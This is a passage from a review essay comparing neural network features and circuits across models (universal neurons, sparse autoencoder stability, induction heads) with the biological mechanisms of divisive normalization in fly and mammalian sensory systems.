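The other three arguments concern the circuit. The weights feeding a curve detector form a readable procedure for finding short pieces of curve lined up along a longer one. Later units that use the detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand to carry out this procedure, and the resulting units behaved much like the trained ones.

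The researchers applied the same methods to high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. These units probably help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Nobody had told the researchers to expect such a feature, so it is less likely that they found it only because they were looking for it.

Olah and colleagues reported both kinds of detector in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on a different image set, Places365. They covered a wider range of networks than Li and colleagues, since the architectures and some of the data differed. But the seven arguments were about InceptionV1, and a unit in AlexNet that looks like a curve detector has not passed the same tests. Olah and colleagues called their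 evidence anecdotal because it lacked closer comparisons between models, and they acknowledged that low-level features might recur even if other features do not. Researchers already widely accepted that the first layer of a vision model learns filters for striped patches, so the features most likely to recur were also the ones nearest the input.

### How good a match to expect by chance

Searching for the best match always produces one, even between networks with nothing in common. Suppose we compare a unit with 10,000 unrelated candidates over 1,000 independent inputs. Its correlation with any one candidate will typically have a magnitude of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The largest of the 10,000 correlations will usually be almost four times that, or about 0.12. With only 100 inputs, it would be about 0.37.

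Units that rarely respond can match even better by chance. If the unit and all the candidates each respond equally strongly to 10 of the 1,000 inputs and not at all to the rest, the best candidate will usually share two or three of the unit's 10 inputs, which gives a correlation of 0.19 or 0.29. This matters because the units that are easiest to interpret often respond to something rare.

Using more inputs shrinks these chance matches. With 100 million independent inputs, the 0.12 in the first example would fall below 0.001. But more inputs don't remove a second kind of uninformative match, which arises when many units depend on the same broad property of the input. If most units in an image classifier become more active when an image has high contrast, nearly any unit in one network will correlate with some unit in another.

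A null baseline therefore has to include these common influences as well as random noise. Li and colleagues gave no such baseline in their main analysis. Their worst matches in the first layer had correlations of about 0.3, and without a baseline we can't tell whether these are partial matches or whether any unit would have correlated that well.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models and added a baseline. They used five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in random seed. They recorded the activations of each model's neurons (the units in the layers between the attention layers) over 100 million tokens, which are words and pieces of words. They then correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the other four.

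For the baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures contain almost the same information as the neurons and depend on the same broad properties of the text. The score for neuron i, called its excess correlation, is

excess correlation of i = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

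If a neuron's best partners have an average correlation of 0.8 and the best mixtures average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this was above 0.5, though they said there was no principled threshold.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, a language model from another family, but was 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Universality might decline as models grow, but Gurnee and colleagues did not have enough models trained from different seeds to test this.

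The neurons that passed usually had clear interpretations. Many responded to a single word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded most to the letter itself and less to tokens that began with it. Others tracked whether the previous token contained a comma, the current token's position in the text, or whether the text was about medicine. A neuron's closest match tended to be at a similar depth in the other model.

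These percentages measure how many single neurons line up across models, not how many features the models share, because the baseline subtracts any match that a random mixture could achieve. Two models could both spread a concept over fifty neurons without any of those neurons passing. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. They compared models with the same architecture and data, the easiest case, to get a rough limit on how much single neurons would match between models that differ more.

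"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" also found a looser similarity in the weights. Past about the middle of the network, neurons that raise the probability of a particular group of next tokens become more common. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such a group predominate. This pattern was very consistent across five models trained from different random seeds, and largely the same in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The general arrangement of these layers therefore recurs much more widely than the individual neurons in them.

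### When universal neurons appear and what they do

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. After 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through, 4.74% of neurons were universal, and after 300,000 steps 5.71% were, so most of the universal neurons must have formed before the first measurement. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers.

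These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over all four partner models. A neuron could therefore count as universal by matching a neuron in just one other model. The percentage also depends heavily on the threshold, which is arbitrary. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4 and only 2.41% passed 0.6.

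Nandan and colleagues then tested what the neurons do by ablation. Setting all the universal neurons to zero substantially changed the model's predictions, while setting all the others, about 95% of the total, to zero changed them very little. This would be a startling result if correct, and it needs replication before other claims rely on it.

The comparison may also fail to isolate the effect of universality. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing neurons with large weights should do more damage whether or not they have counterparts in other networks. A fairer control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons with similar-sized weights from the same layers. Matching the layers is especially important because Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons in the first layer mattered far more than those in later layers.

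### Comparing whole activation spaces

Researchers can also compare all the activity in a layer at once instead of matching individual units. They can measure how similarly each network responds to every pair of inputs, then check whether the two sets of similarities agree. They can also fit a linear map that predicts the second network's activations from the first's. In a stricter version called stitching, they feed the map's output into the second network's remaining layers and measure how well the combined network performs.

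Results from these methods conflict. Gurnee and colleagues cite studies of networks that differed only in their starting weights. Some studies found very low similarity between the networks, while others stitched networks together with little loss of performance. These findings are partly compatible, since a linear map can convert between two sets of axes that look nothing alike.

A linear map that predicts a unit from 1,000 others has 1,000 adjustable weights, so with only 1,000 inputs it can usually fit the unit perfectly even if the networks are unrelated. The map therefore has to be tested on inputs that were not used to fit it. Even a good score on new inputs summarizes a whole layer and does not identify which features are shared. The score can be high because both networks represent the same few broad properties that account for most of the variation. The argument that all models are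 converging on one representation also uses high scores as evidence, but it needs theoretical support too.

### Features from sparse autoencoders change with the seed

Dictionary features seem like a natural compromise if single neurons are the wrong unit and whole layers are too coarse. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder direction for detecting the feature and a decoder direction for rebuilding the model's activations. Researchers usually compare features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

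Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features when only their random seeds differ. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. An algorithm then paired the 32,768 features in one dictionary with those in the other to maximize their average similarity. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

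This threshold is demanding, because activations in this layer have 768 dimensions and the best of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with any given feature. Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30% with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine autoencoders, on average about 35% of each dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the second dictionary responded to something quite different.

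An appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that training was robust to the seed, based on two seeds and three layers. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder. The older type penalises the total activity of the features, while the newer TopK type keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input. Paulo and Belrose found that the older type gave more consistent features and that consistency fell as dictionaries grew.

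They also found a possible flaw in a study that matched features between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The team that made the autoencoders used in the study told them it had trained every autoencoder with the same random seed, so features might have matched partly because they started from the same initial values.

All of these comparisons were made within a single model, so they measure how much disagreement the method produces when the underlying model is identical. They can't show that two models have different features. If 40% of features matched between dictionaries from two models, the models could still be as similar as the method can detect. Any comparison between models therefore needs a comparison within each model to set the upper limit on the match rate.

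### Unstable features may share a subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature in one autoencoder had a close match in the other 95. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Most features recurred either in almost every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

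Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of removing a set of stable features with that of removing four times as many unstable ones, since unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to the model's predictions. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features tended to mention surface details such as parts of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

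Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features are not simply noise, but occupy a part of the activation space that recurs from run to run and that each run divides up differently. They estimated that these features span about 60% as many dimensions as the full space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of an average direction, so some overlap between runs is guaranteed. The better evidence is that each run's subspace fitted the features of other runs about as well as its own. When they built artificial data with known features in a small subspace, autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

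Li and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about image classifiers. A failed match between individual features is therefore ambiguous, because two dictionaries may divide up the same activity differently. But this also weakens the idea that features are natural units that any good method would find. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

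### Matching features after a rotation

Comparisons between models also have to allow for a possible rotation of the transformer's main channel. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested how much this matters using nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. An autoencoder trained on one version did badly on the others, and from the third layer onward its reconstructions were on average worse than always guessing the mean activation.

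The author then used one batch of inputs to fit a rotation between each pair of models. With this correction alone, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variation in the other models' activations. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as expected if the seed determines which axes a model uses.

The evidence for shared features is weaker than these reconstruction scores suggest. In a much smaller transformer trained on sequences of brackets, the author also tested an autoencoder on random noise with the same mean and pattern of variation as the real activations. It accounted for 94% to 98% of the variation in the noise, compared with about 98% to 99% for another model's activations after rotation. A high score therefore mostly shows that the two models' activations vary along the same directions after rotation, not necessarily that the models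 have the same features.

Comparing when the features are active is a better test. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two models was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. So the rotation reveals a real similarity, but most features still respond differently in the two models. In the small transformer, even after alignment, the effects of removing a component from one model correlated only moderately (0.52 to 0.69) with the effects in another.

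Another of the preprint's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on different versions of Pythia-70m matched with an average cosine of over 0.9. If the models' axes differed by a random rotation, the best match should have a cosine of only about 0.16 for a dictionary of this size. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders began from the same random weights and many of their decoder directions barely moved during training, much as Paulo and Belrose suspected for Gemma 2. If so, the high cosines would reflect the autoencoders' shared starting weights rather than a similarity between the models.

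The problem with rotations does not affect the universal neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating a layer of neurons generally changes what the network computes. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the neurons' activity rather than their directions, and a neuron's activity stays the same whichever axes the main channel uses.

### Matching features between different language models

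The language models discussed so far differ only in seed. Models that differ in other ways are harder to compare because they may split text into different tokens, and their activation spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. If the numbers of dimensions differ, the cosine between a feature in one model and a feature in the other isn't defined without a map from one space to the other.

Lan and colleagues attempted such a comparison in their 2024 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. Nandan and colleagues describe the result as significant alignment between the models' features. This is encouraging for weak universality, but "significant" means only that the features aligned better than chance, which could happen even if most individual features had no close counterpart.

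Later work has tried to transfer features between models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who fitted maps between language models of different sizes. They used a small model's autoencoder as the starting point for training one on a larger model, which saved substantial computation. This saving would be hard to explain if the two models had unrelated features, but a good starting point can save computation even when training later changes many of the features.

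A crosscoder avoids the matching step because it is a single dictionary trained on two models at once. Each feature has a single activity level but a separate direction in each model, and a feature that belongs to only one model should have almost no effect in the other. Because the dictionary has limited room and one shared entry takes up less of it than two separate ones, training might merge two features that are merely correlated. A useful null baseline would be a crosscoder trained on two models with one model's inputs shuffled, so that any remaining shared features must come from the method.

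### Matched responses and fitted equations

A match shows only that two units respond similarly to the inputs researchers tried, so the units may still detect different features, like the fur-texture and dog-body detectors. The universal neuron that responds to medical text could be an example. Much of the medical writing in Gurnee and colleagues' dataset consists of research abstracts, so one model's neuron could respond to medical content while the matching neuron in another model responds to the style of an abstract.

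Features that match across two models may still have different effects. For example, both models could represent whether a sentence is a question, but only one might use this to choose its next word. To find out, researchers have to change the feature in each model and compare the effects.

An equation fitted to a neuron allows stronger tests than a correlation between two units, because it also predicts responses in conditions that nobody has tried. Olsen and colleagues could calculate how the fly's projection neurons should respond to new odours, and then check. A correlation provides no way to calculate responses to new inputs. It gives some reason to expect that the units will agree on more inputs of the same sort, but none to expect it on inputs of a different sort.

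The work on curve detectors comes closest to a fitted equation. If a unit responds to curves of a particular radius and orientation, we can predict how it will respond to drawings that the network never saw in training, and Olah and colleagues tested such predictions in InceptionV1. Researchers could show the same artificial curves to the supposed curve detectors in AlexNet and VGG19 and compare how their responses change with radius and orientation. If the responses changed in the same way, this would be evidence for a shared computation, at least over that range of stimuli.

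One clear advantage of matching studies over fits of the normalization equation is that they include a count of failures. Gurnee and colleagues scored every neuron in the model, and about 97,000 did not pass.

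## Intervening on the biological mechanisms of normalization

The normalization equation predicts how much a mask stimulus will reduce a neuron's response, but it doesn't specify which biological mechanism performs the division. Physiologists have proposed several mechanisms, most of which can produce similar response curves. To choose between them, experimenters have blocked chemical signals or switched particular cells on and off, then checked whether the suppression persisted.

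### Dividing by leaking current

A neuron receives signals through synapses, junctions where other neurons release chemicals that open channels in its membrane. Current flows through the open channels and changes the neuron's voltage. Ohm's law gives the size of the change as V = I/g, where I is the current and g is the conductance, a measure of how easily charge crosses the membrane. In shunting inhibition, some synapses raise g without adding net current.

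A current of 0.1 nanoamps changes the voltage of a neuron with a conductance of 10 nanosiemens by 10 millivolts. If other neurons double the conductance, the same current changes the voltage by 5 millivolts. When the driving input sets the current and the normalization pool sets the added conductance, V = I/g has the form of the normalization equation, with the resting conductance in place of σ.

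Carandini et al. proposed this mechanism in the 1997 study that tested the equation in monkey V1. In their model, a neuron's current depends only on its input from the thalamus, and its conductance depends only on its input from other cortical neurons. A complementary arrangement of excitation and inhibition ensures that each source of input affects only one of these properties.

Shunting inhibition should also make responses faster as it makes them weaker. A membrane stores charge, and its voltage takes a time proportional to 1/g to settle, so doubling the conductance halves both the voltage and the settling time. Retinal responses do change this way when the background light or the contrast increases. In V1 the evidence is mixed. Conductance does grow with contrast, but the amount depends on the grating's orientation. It should be the same for every orientation if the inhibition came from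 a pool containing neurons of every preference, since such a pool should respond equally to all orientations.

Dividing a neuron's voltage doesn't necessarily divide its firing rate, because each spike also briefly increases the neuron's conductance by a large amount. Physiologists now agree that extra conductance divides the firing rate only if the conductance fluctuates over time, as it would if it came from the noisy activity of other neurons.

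### Tired synapses, quiet backgrounds and weaker loops

Other proposals need no extra inhibition. One relies on synaptic depression, the weakening of a synapse with use. In a simple model, a synapse whose input fires at rate f keeps a fraction 1/(1 + f/f₀) of its full strength, where f₀ is a constant. Suppose a test grating adds T to the firing of some thalamic fibres and a mask adds M to the same fibres. The part of the test signal that gets through is

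T / (1 + (T + M)/f₀) = f₀T / (f₀ + T + M)

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 1 and f₀ in place of σ. The mask's own signal also gets through, but largely cancels in a V1 neuron whose linear filter prefers the other orientation.

Synaptic depression could explain cross-orientation suppression because thalamic neurons respond to gratings of almost any orientation, so both overlaid gratings excite the same fibres. It can't explain why a grating outside the receptive field suppresses a V1 neuron, since that grating excites different fibres.

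Another possibility is that strong stimuli reduce the random fluctuations in a neuron's voltage. Suppose the threshold for firing is 10 millivolts above rest and a stimulus raises the average voltage by 6. The neuron then fires only when a fluctuation adds at least 4 more. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 millivolts, the voltage is above threshold about 16% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 millivolts lowers this to about 2%.

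Voltage fluctuations in V1 shrink as contrast rises, which could contribute to the levelling off of responses and to suppression by a mask. A stimulus strong enough to push the average voltage past the threshold would overcome the effect, much as a strong test stimulus overcomes a mask. But the proposal does not explain why high contrast reduces the fluctuations.

Finally, a circuit can divide its response by amplifying its input less. If a group of neurons feeds a fraction w of its activity back to itself as excitation, its response R to an input I satisfies R = I + wR, so R = I/(1 − w). Reducing w from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the amplification from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2, which cuts the response by 60%. *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity* (Heeger and Zemlianova, 2020) describes circuits of this type, which amplify weak inputs more than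 strong ones. Such loops could also account for suppression from outside the receptive field, because connections within the cortex link neurons that respond to different parts of an image.

These mechanisms are compatible. *Canonical Neural Computation*, the Florence workshop's report, predicted that division in V1 would come from several at once, and added nonlinear responses in the thalamus itself as another possible mechanism.

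### Blocking inhibition in the fly

GABA is the main inhibitory transmitter in both the fly's antennal lobe and the mammalian cortex. If inhibition performs the division in normalization, a drug that blocks GABA receptors should stop a mask from suppressing neurons' responses.

Olsen and colleagues tried this on the fly's projection neurons, mixing a private odour with the public odour that serves as the mask. They used two drugs to block both major types of GABA receptor, GABA-A and GABA-B. The response to the mixture rose until it no longer differed significantly from the response to the private odour alone. They made only five recordings, too few to show that no suppression remained, but inhibition clearly accounts for most of the suppression.

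The site of the inhibition helps explain why it adds to the denominator instead of simply scaling the output. Olsen and Wilson (2008), in *Lateral presynaptic inhibition mediates gain control in an olfactory circuit*, had traced it mainly to the receptor neurons' terminals, which pass signals to the projection neurons. A projection neuron's response levels off partly because these synapses depress and partly because the neuron needs time to recover after each spike. Inhibition acts on an earlier step, the calcium influx that triggers transmitter release. It therefore takes stronger receptor neuron activity to reach the maximum response, but the maximum stays the same.

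So the two parts of the fly's equation have different causes, with the levelling off arising within each compartment and the effect of the mask coming from the other compartments. When Olsen and colleagues presented a private odour alo​ne to the compartment VM7, the drugs did not change its response curve. The two parts may still interact, since *Short-Term Plasticity Regulates Both Divisive Normalization and Adaptive Responses in Drosophila Olfactory System* (2021) modelled the same data and concluded that the way synapses change in strength with recent use is also crucial to the normalization.

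The drug experiments identify the transmitter but not the cells that release it. Strube-Bloss, Grabe and colleagues (2017), in *Calcium imaging revealed no modulatory effect on odor-evoked responses*, silenced two groups of inhibitory neurons that each connect many compartments. Odour responses did not change at the input or the output of the antennal lobe. Either other inhibitory neurons normalize the responses, or enough inhibition remained to do so. Researchers therefore know more about the chemistry of normalization than about its wiring, even in this unusually accessible circuit.

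### The same test in the cat's visual cortex

Katzner, Busse and Carandini (2011), in *GABA(A) Inhibition Controls Response Gain in Visual Cortex*, did a comparable experiment in V1. They used a small electric current to release gabazine, a drug that blocks only GABA-A receptors, from a fine pipette next to the neurons they were recording.

The drug increased responses by as much as 300% and made neurons slightly less selective for orientation and direction, often by raising the response to every orientation. But responses still levelled off as contrast rose, and a second grating at right angles still suppressed them.

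The invented V1 neuron shows why this result is evidence against inhibition doing the division. It fired 50 spikes per second to the 20% test grating alone and 17 when the mask was present. If GABA-A inhibition supplied the mask's term in the denominator, blocking it would raise the response with the mask back to 50. If inhibition only scaled the neuron's output, a drug that doubled that output would give 100 without the mask and 33 with it, so the mask would still remove two thirds of the response. Katzner and colleagues found the second pattern, which means that gabazine changed γ in the equation but not the denominator.

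The fly experiment blocked both types of GABA receptor, while gabazine leaves GABA-B receptors working. GABA-B receptors can't easily explain the cat's result, though, because they act slowly and cross-orientation suppression begins almost at once. Gabazine from a pipette also reaches only nearby cells, so the cat experiment doesn't rule out inhibition in the retina or thalamus.

An origin before V1 would fit other evidence about cross-orientation suppression. Like the responses of thalamic neurons, this suppression doesn't depend on most features of the mask, including orientation, and it doesn't weaken when the mask stays on for a long time. Suppression from outside the receptive field is more like the responses of V1 neurons. It depends on orientation, adapts to prolonged stimulation and arrives later. Inhibition within V1 may contribute to this second kind, though physiologists still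 disagree about whether it does. The normalization equation therefore describes two effects in the same neuron that probably have different sources.

### Switching cells on and off with light

A drug that blocks GABA receptors affects synapses from every kind of inhibitory neuron. Optogenetics is more selective. Experimenters use genetic methods to put light-sensitive proteins into one type of cell, then use light to raise or lower those cells' activity.

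Many of these experiments target neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin, a large class of inhibitory cells that act on or near the bodies of excitatory neurons. In mouse V1, raising or lowering the activity of these inhibitory cells strongly changed how much excitatory neurons fired but only modestly changed which stimuli they preferred. The inhibitory cells can therefore control gain. For them to carry out normalization, their influence would also have to grow with the activity of the pool, which doesn't follow from this result.

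*Contrast gain control occurs independently of both parvalbumin-positive interneuron activity and shunting inhibition in auditory cortex* (2020) separated these two claims by testing whether neurons still lowered their gain for high-contrast sounds when light suppressed the parvalbumin cells. Suppressing the cells increased overall gain but did not affect the adjustment to contrast. This agrees with the gabazine result, which came from a different sensory system and a different method. It is weaker evidence, however, because the intervention was mild. With low-contrast sounds, suppressing the cells raised maximum responses by a median of only 1.4%, so the experiment might have missed a small contribution to normalization.

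Other experiments activated excitatory cells some distance from the neuron under study. In mouse V1, this makes a resting neuron fire more but suppresses one that is already responding to a visual stimulus. Both effects fit a form of the normalization equation in which the distant input appears in the numerator and the denominator. In 2016 Sato and colleagues combined this kind of stimulation with recordings from inside neurons to see which synaptic inputs changed. They traced the division to a drop in excitation rather than a rise in inhibition, which is what a loop that amplifies less would produce.

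### A network that divides without a divider

Kenneth Miller and colleagues developed the stabilized supralinear network, a model of how the same connections could first add and then divide. In this model, each neuron's firing rate is its input raised to a power greater than one. An extra unit of input therefore has more effect on an active neuron than on a quiet one, and the connections between neurons become effectively stronger as activity rises.

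When the stimulus is weak, the connections between neurons have little effect, so neurons mostly follow their external input. The response to two stimuli together can then be larger than the sum of the responses to each alone. As the stimulus gets stronger, excitatory neurons excite one another more, but inhibitory neurons also become more effective and keep the activity from growing out of control. The network then cancels much of any further input, and the response to two stimuli is smaller than the sum of the separate responses.

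This explains some observations that the basic equation doesn't. A stimulus surrounding the receptive field can increase a neuron's response to a weak central stimulus but suppress its response to a strong one. In the basic equation, a surround that doesn't drive the neuron can only suppress it. The model also reproduces the finding that a neuron's preferred stimulus size shrinks steadily as contrast rises.

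The normalization equation roughly summarises what the whole network in the model does, and no single cell adds up the normalization pool or performs a division. If the model is right, normalization in the cortex is a consequence of exponentiation and recurrent connections rather than a separate module. Carandini and Heeger listed exponentiation, recurrent amplification and normalization as separate canonical computations, so in the cortex their list may count some of the same mechanisms twice.

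A model of this kind can match the average response and still be wrong about nearly every individual neuron. *Mechanistic basis of dynamic and heterogeneous divisive normalization in visual cortex* (2025) sets a harder test. It used calcium imaging to record excitatory and parvalbumin neurons in the mouse, and argues that a mechanism must explain the full spread of responses across neurons because their inputs and firing rates vary so widely.

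Trial-to-trial variability offers another test. In a 2024 review, Goris and colleagues noted that manipulations that make V1 responses to combined stimuli smaller than the sum of the responses to each stimulus alone often make them less variable too, and suggested that the two effects may have a common origin. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits of macaque primary visual cortex* reports recordings from all layers of V1 in which larger stimuli suppressed responses without always reducing their variability. A single origin is therefore unlikely to explain every case, although the two effects could still share a cause in some layers or for some stimulus sizes.

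### From different mechanisms to a shared computation

Carandini and Heeger took the contrast between the fly and the mammalian cortex as evidence that the same computation recurs across systems, but not the same mechanism. The contrast rules out the simplest alternative, that both systems divide because both rely on local GABA inhibition. It doesn't show that the two mechanisms perform the same computation, because experimenters would also find two mechanisms if the fly and the cat performed different computations that happened to give similar curves. The claim that the computation is the same still depends on how closely one equation fits the curves from both animals.

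The variety of mechanisms also bears on why normalization is common. Carandini and Heeger argue that it is common because it is useful, much as the evolution of wings from different parts in birds and insects is good evidence that flight is useful. However, leaky membranes, synapses that weaken with use, and recurrent loops all produce something like division without much special arrangement, so normalization might be common partly because neurons can hardly avoid it. To support the explanation based on usefulness, researchers would need to show that circuits have normalization where it helps and lack it where it would do harm.

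Each mechanism also departs from the equation in its own way. Shunting inhibition changes the timing of responses, synaptic depression works only between signals that share fibres, and the supralinear network turns suppression into facilitation when stimuli are weak. It is fair to say that two systems perform the same computation if these departures are small across the stimuli an animal normally meets, but if the departures are large, the systems share only a rough description. Researchers can measure the size of the departures without settling the philosophical dispute over whether a description that leaves out mechanisms explains anything.

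### The canonical microcircuit

Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin made the stronger claim that the wiring itself recurs across the cerebral cortex. Their canonical microcircuit has three groups of neurons: excitatory ones in the upper layers, excitatory ones in the deep layers, and inhibitory ones. All three groups connect to one another and receive input from the thalamus. This input is fairly weak, so the excitatory neurons amplify it through feedback loops, and the inhibitory neurons limit this amplification.

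Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge based the circuit partly on recordings from inside neurons in the cat's V1. When they electrically stimulated the fibres from the thalamus, the neurons were briefly excited and then inhibited for much longer. A model with the three groups reproduced this sequence. Evidence that the circuit extends beyond V1 comes largely from anatomy. *Canonical Neural Computation* describes the types, arrangement and connections of cortical neurons as highly stereotyped. Much the same layers process visual orientation in V1 and economic value in the parietal cortex, and plan eye movements in the frontal cortex.

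Circuits this similar can still perform very different computations. The workshop's participants warned that one could know everything about a circuit's average connectivity and still not understand it, because what matters may be which individual neurons connect. The anatomical evidence is about architecture, and in the extreme case of transformers, two networks with identical architectures can do unrelated things because their weights differ.

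Miller judged in 2016 that the idea of a fundamental cortical circuit performing canonical computations remained compelling but was far from proven. He saw evidence in sensory areas for two operations, one that builds selectivity from incoming signals and one in which recurrent input cancels much of the external input. He also noted that cortex changes in important ways between sensory areas and motor and frontal areas, and that it might differ between rodents and species whose cortex groups neurons with similar preferences into columns.

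In a critical history of the search, Alessio Plebe argued that researchers had neglected how the cortex develops. The cortex begins as a fairly uniform sheet, and patterns of input then help differentiate its areas. Areas might therefore look alike because they started alike, even if experience has since given them different circuits. On this view, the rules of development may vary less from area to area than the finished circuits do.

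The Florence participants proposed a modest use for the canonical microcircuit, as a null hypothesis. Researchers would assume that an area has the standard circuit, then look for departures from it. This reverses the null baseline used for artificial networks. Assuming sameness helps researchers notice specialised circuits, but it also makes weak data look like support for the canonical circuit. If an experiment is too coarse to detect a difference, its failure to find one shouldn't count as evidence for that circuit.

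### What the interventions could settle

An equation fitted to neural responses usually can't show where the division takes place. Area MT, for example, may normalize its own responses or merely inherit suppression from V1. Carandini and Heeger noted that the source of a divisive signal is generally uncertain unless the anatomy is known and experimenters can manipulate signals at several stages. For MT, that would mean preventing the suppression in V1 and testing whether any remained in MT.

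Finding the mechanism that performs the division would also matter in medicine. Researchers have linked deficits in normalization to epilepsy, schizophrenia and other disorders, but as *Canonical Neural Computation* remarks, a doctor couldn't "treat the denominator". A treatment would have to act on whatever produces the denominator in the affected part of the brain. Gabazine tripled or quadrupled the responses of some V1 neurons without changing how a mask suppressed them, so a drug chosen because inhibition seemed the obvious way to divide could have large effects without correcting normalization.

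## Finding and testing the same circuits in different language models

Researchers can replace the output of any single component of a language model without altering anything else, which no drug can do in a brain. This lets them test whether similar components have similar functions in different models, as well as whether similar features appear. The strongest candidate for a recurring circuit is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

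### How an induction head works

At each position in a text, an attention head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. Each weight depends on how well a query, computed from the current position, matches a key, computed from the position being weighted. The head copies information from these positions in proportion to their weights. A head "attends" to the positions with large weights.

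Take the text "Ada Byron met Ada", and suppose that each word is one token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads that would together predict "Byron" as the next word:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Byron", it adds a record that the preceding token was "Ada".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Ada". The query matches keys that record "Ada" as the preceding token, so the head attends to "Byron".
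3. The induction head copies "Byron" to the final position, which raises the probability of "Byron" as the next token.

This takes two layers because the position of "Byron" initially holds information only about "Byron". A head in an earlier layer must record there that the previous token was "Ada" before a head in a later layer can match a query for "the token after Ada".

The rule works whatever the two tokens are, so it can complete pairs that never occurred in the training data. To detect induction heads, researchers therefore show a model a string of random tokens twice, so that knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help it predict the second copy. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention, during the second copy, that goes to the token induction would predict. For example, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) averaged this score over 1,000 strings of 50 tokens in *Which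 Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* A head that spread its attention evenly over one of these repeated strings would score about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues, using their own version of the test, reported scores of 0.75 to 0.94 for three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model.

They also require an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must raise the probability of the token it attends to. Neither requirement specifies how the head does its job, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2. In this method, an early head at the second "Ada" attends to the first "Ada" and copies its position in the text, which is 1. The induction head adds one to this number and attends to position 2, where it finds "Byron". This method, which they call pointer arithmetic, requires a model to add information about position to its main channel. GPT-2 does this, but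 the models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not. An induction head in GPT-2 and one in those models can therefore perform the same computation by different algorithms.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, examined 34 transformers with one to 40 layers. They tested whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

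The measure uses the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Early in training, the loss was lower at the 500th token than at the 50th by less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap grew abruptly to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Surprisingly, the final gap was about the same in a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

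Induction heads formed in the same window of training in every model with more than one layer. The one-layer models formed none and never showed the abrupt improvement.

The two changes may happen together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn at this point to combine heads from different layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising in those models. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that seemed to explain the window, although the learning rate in their small models was still rising for part of it.

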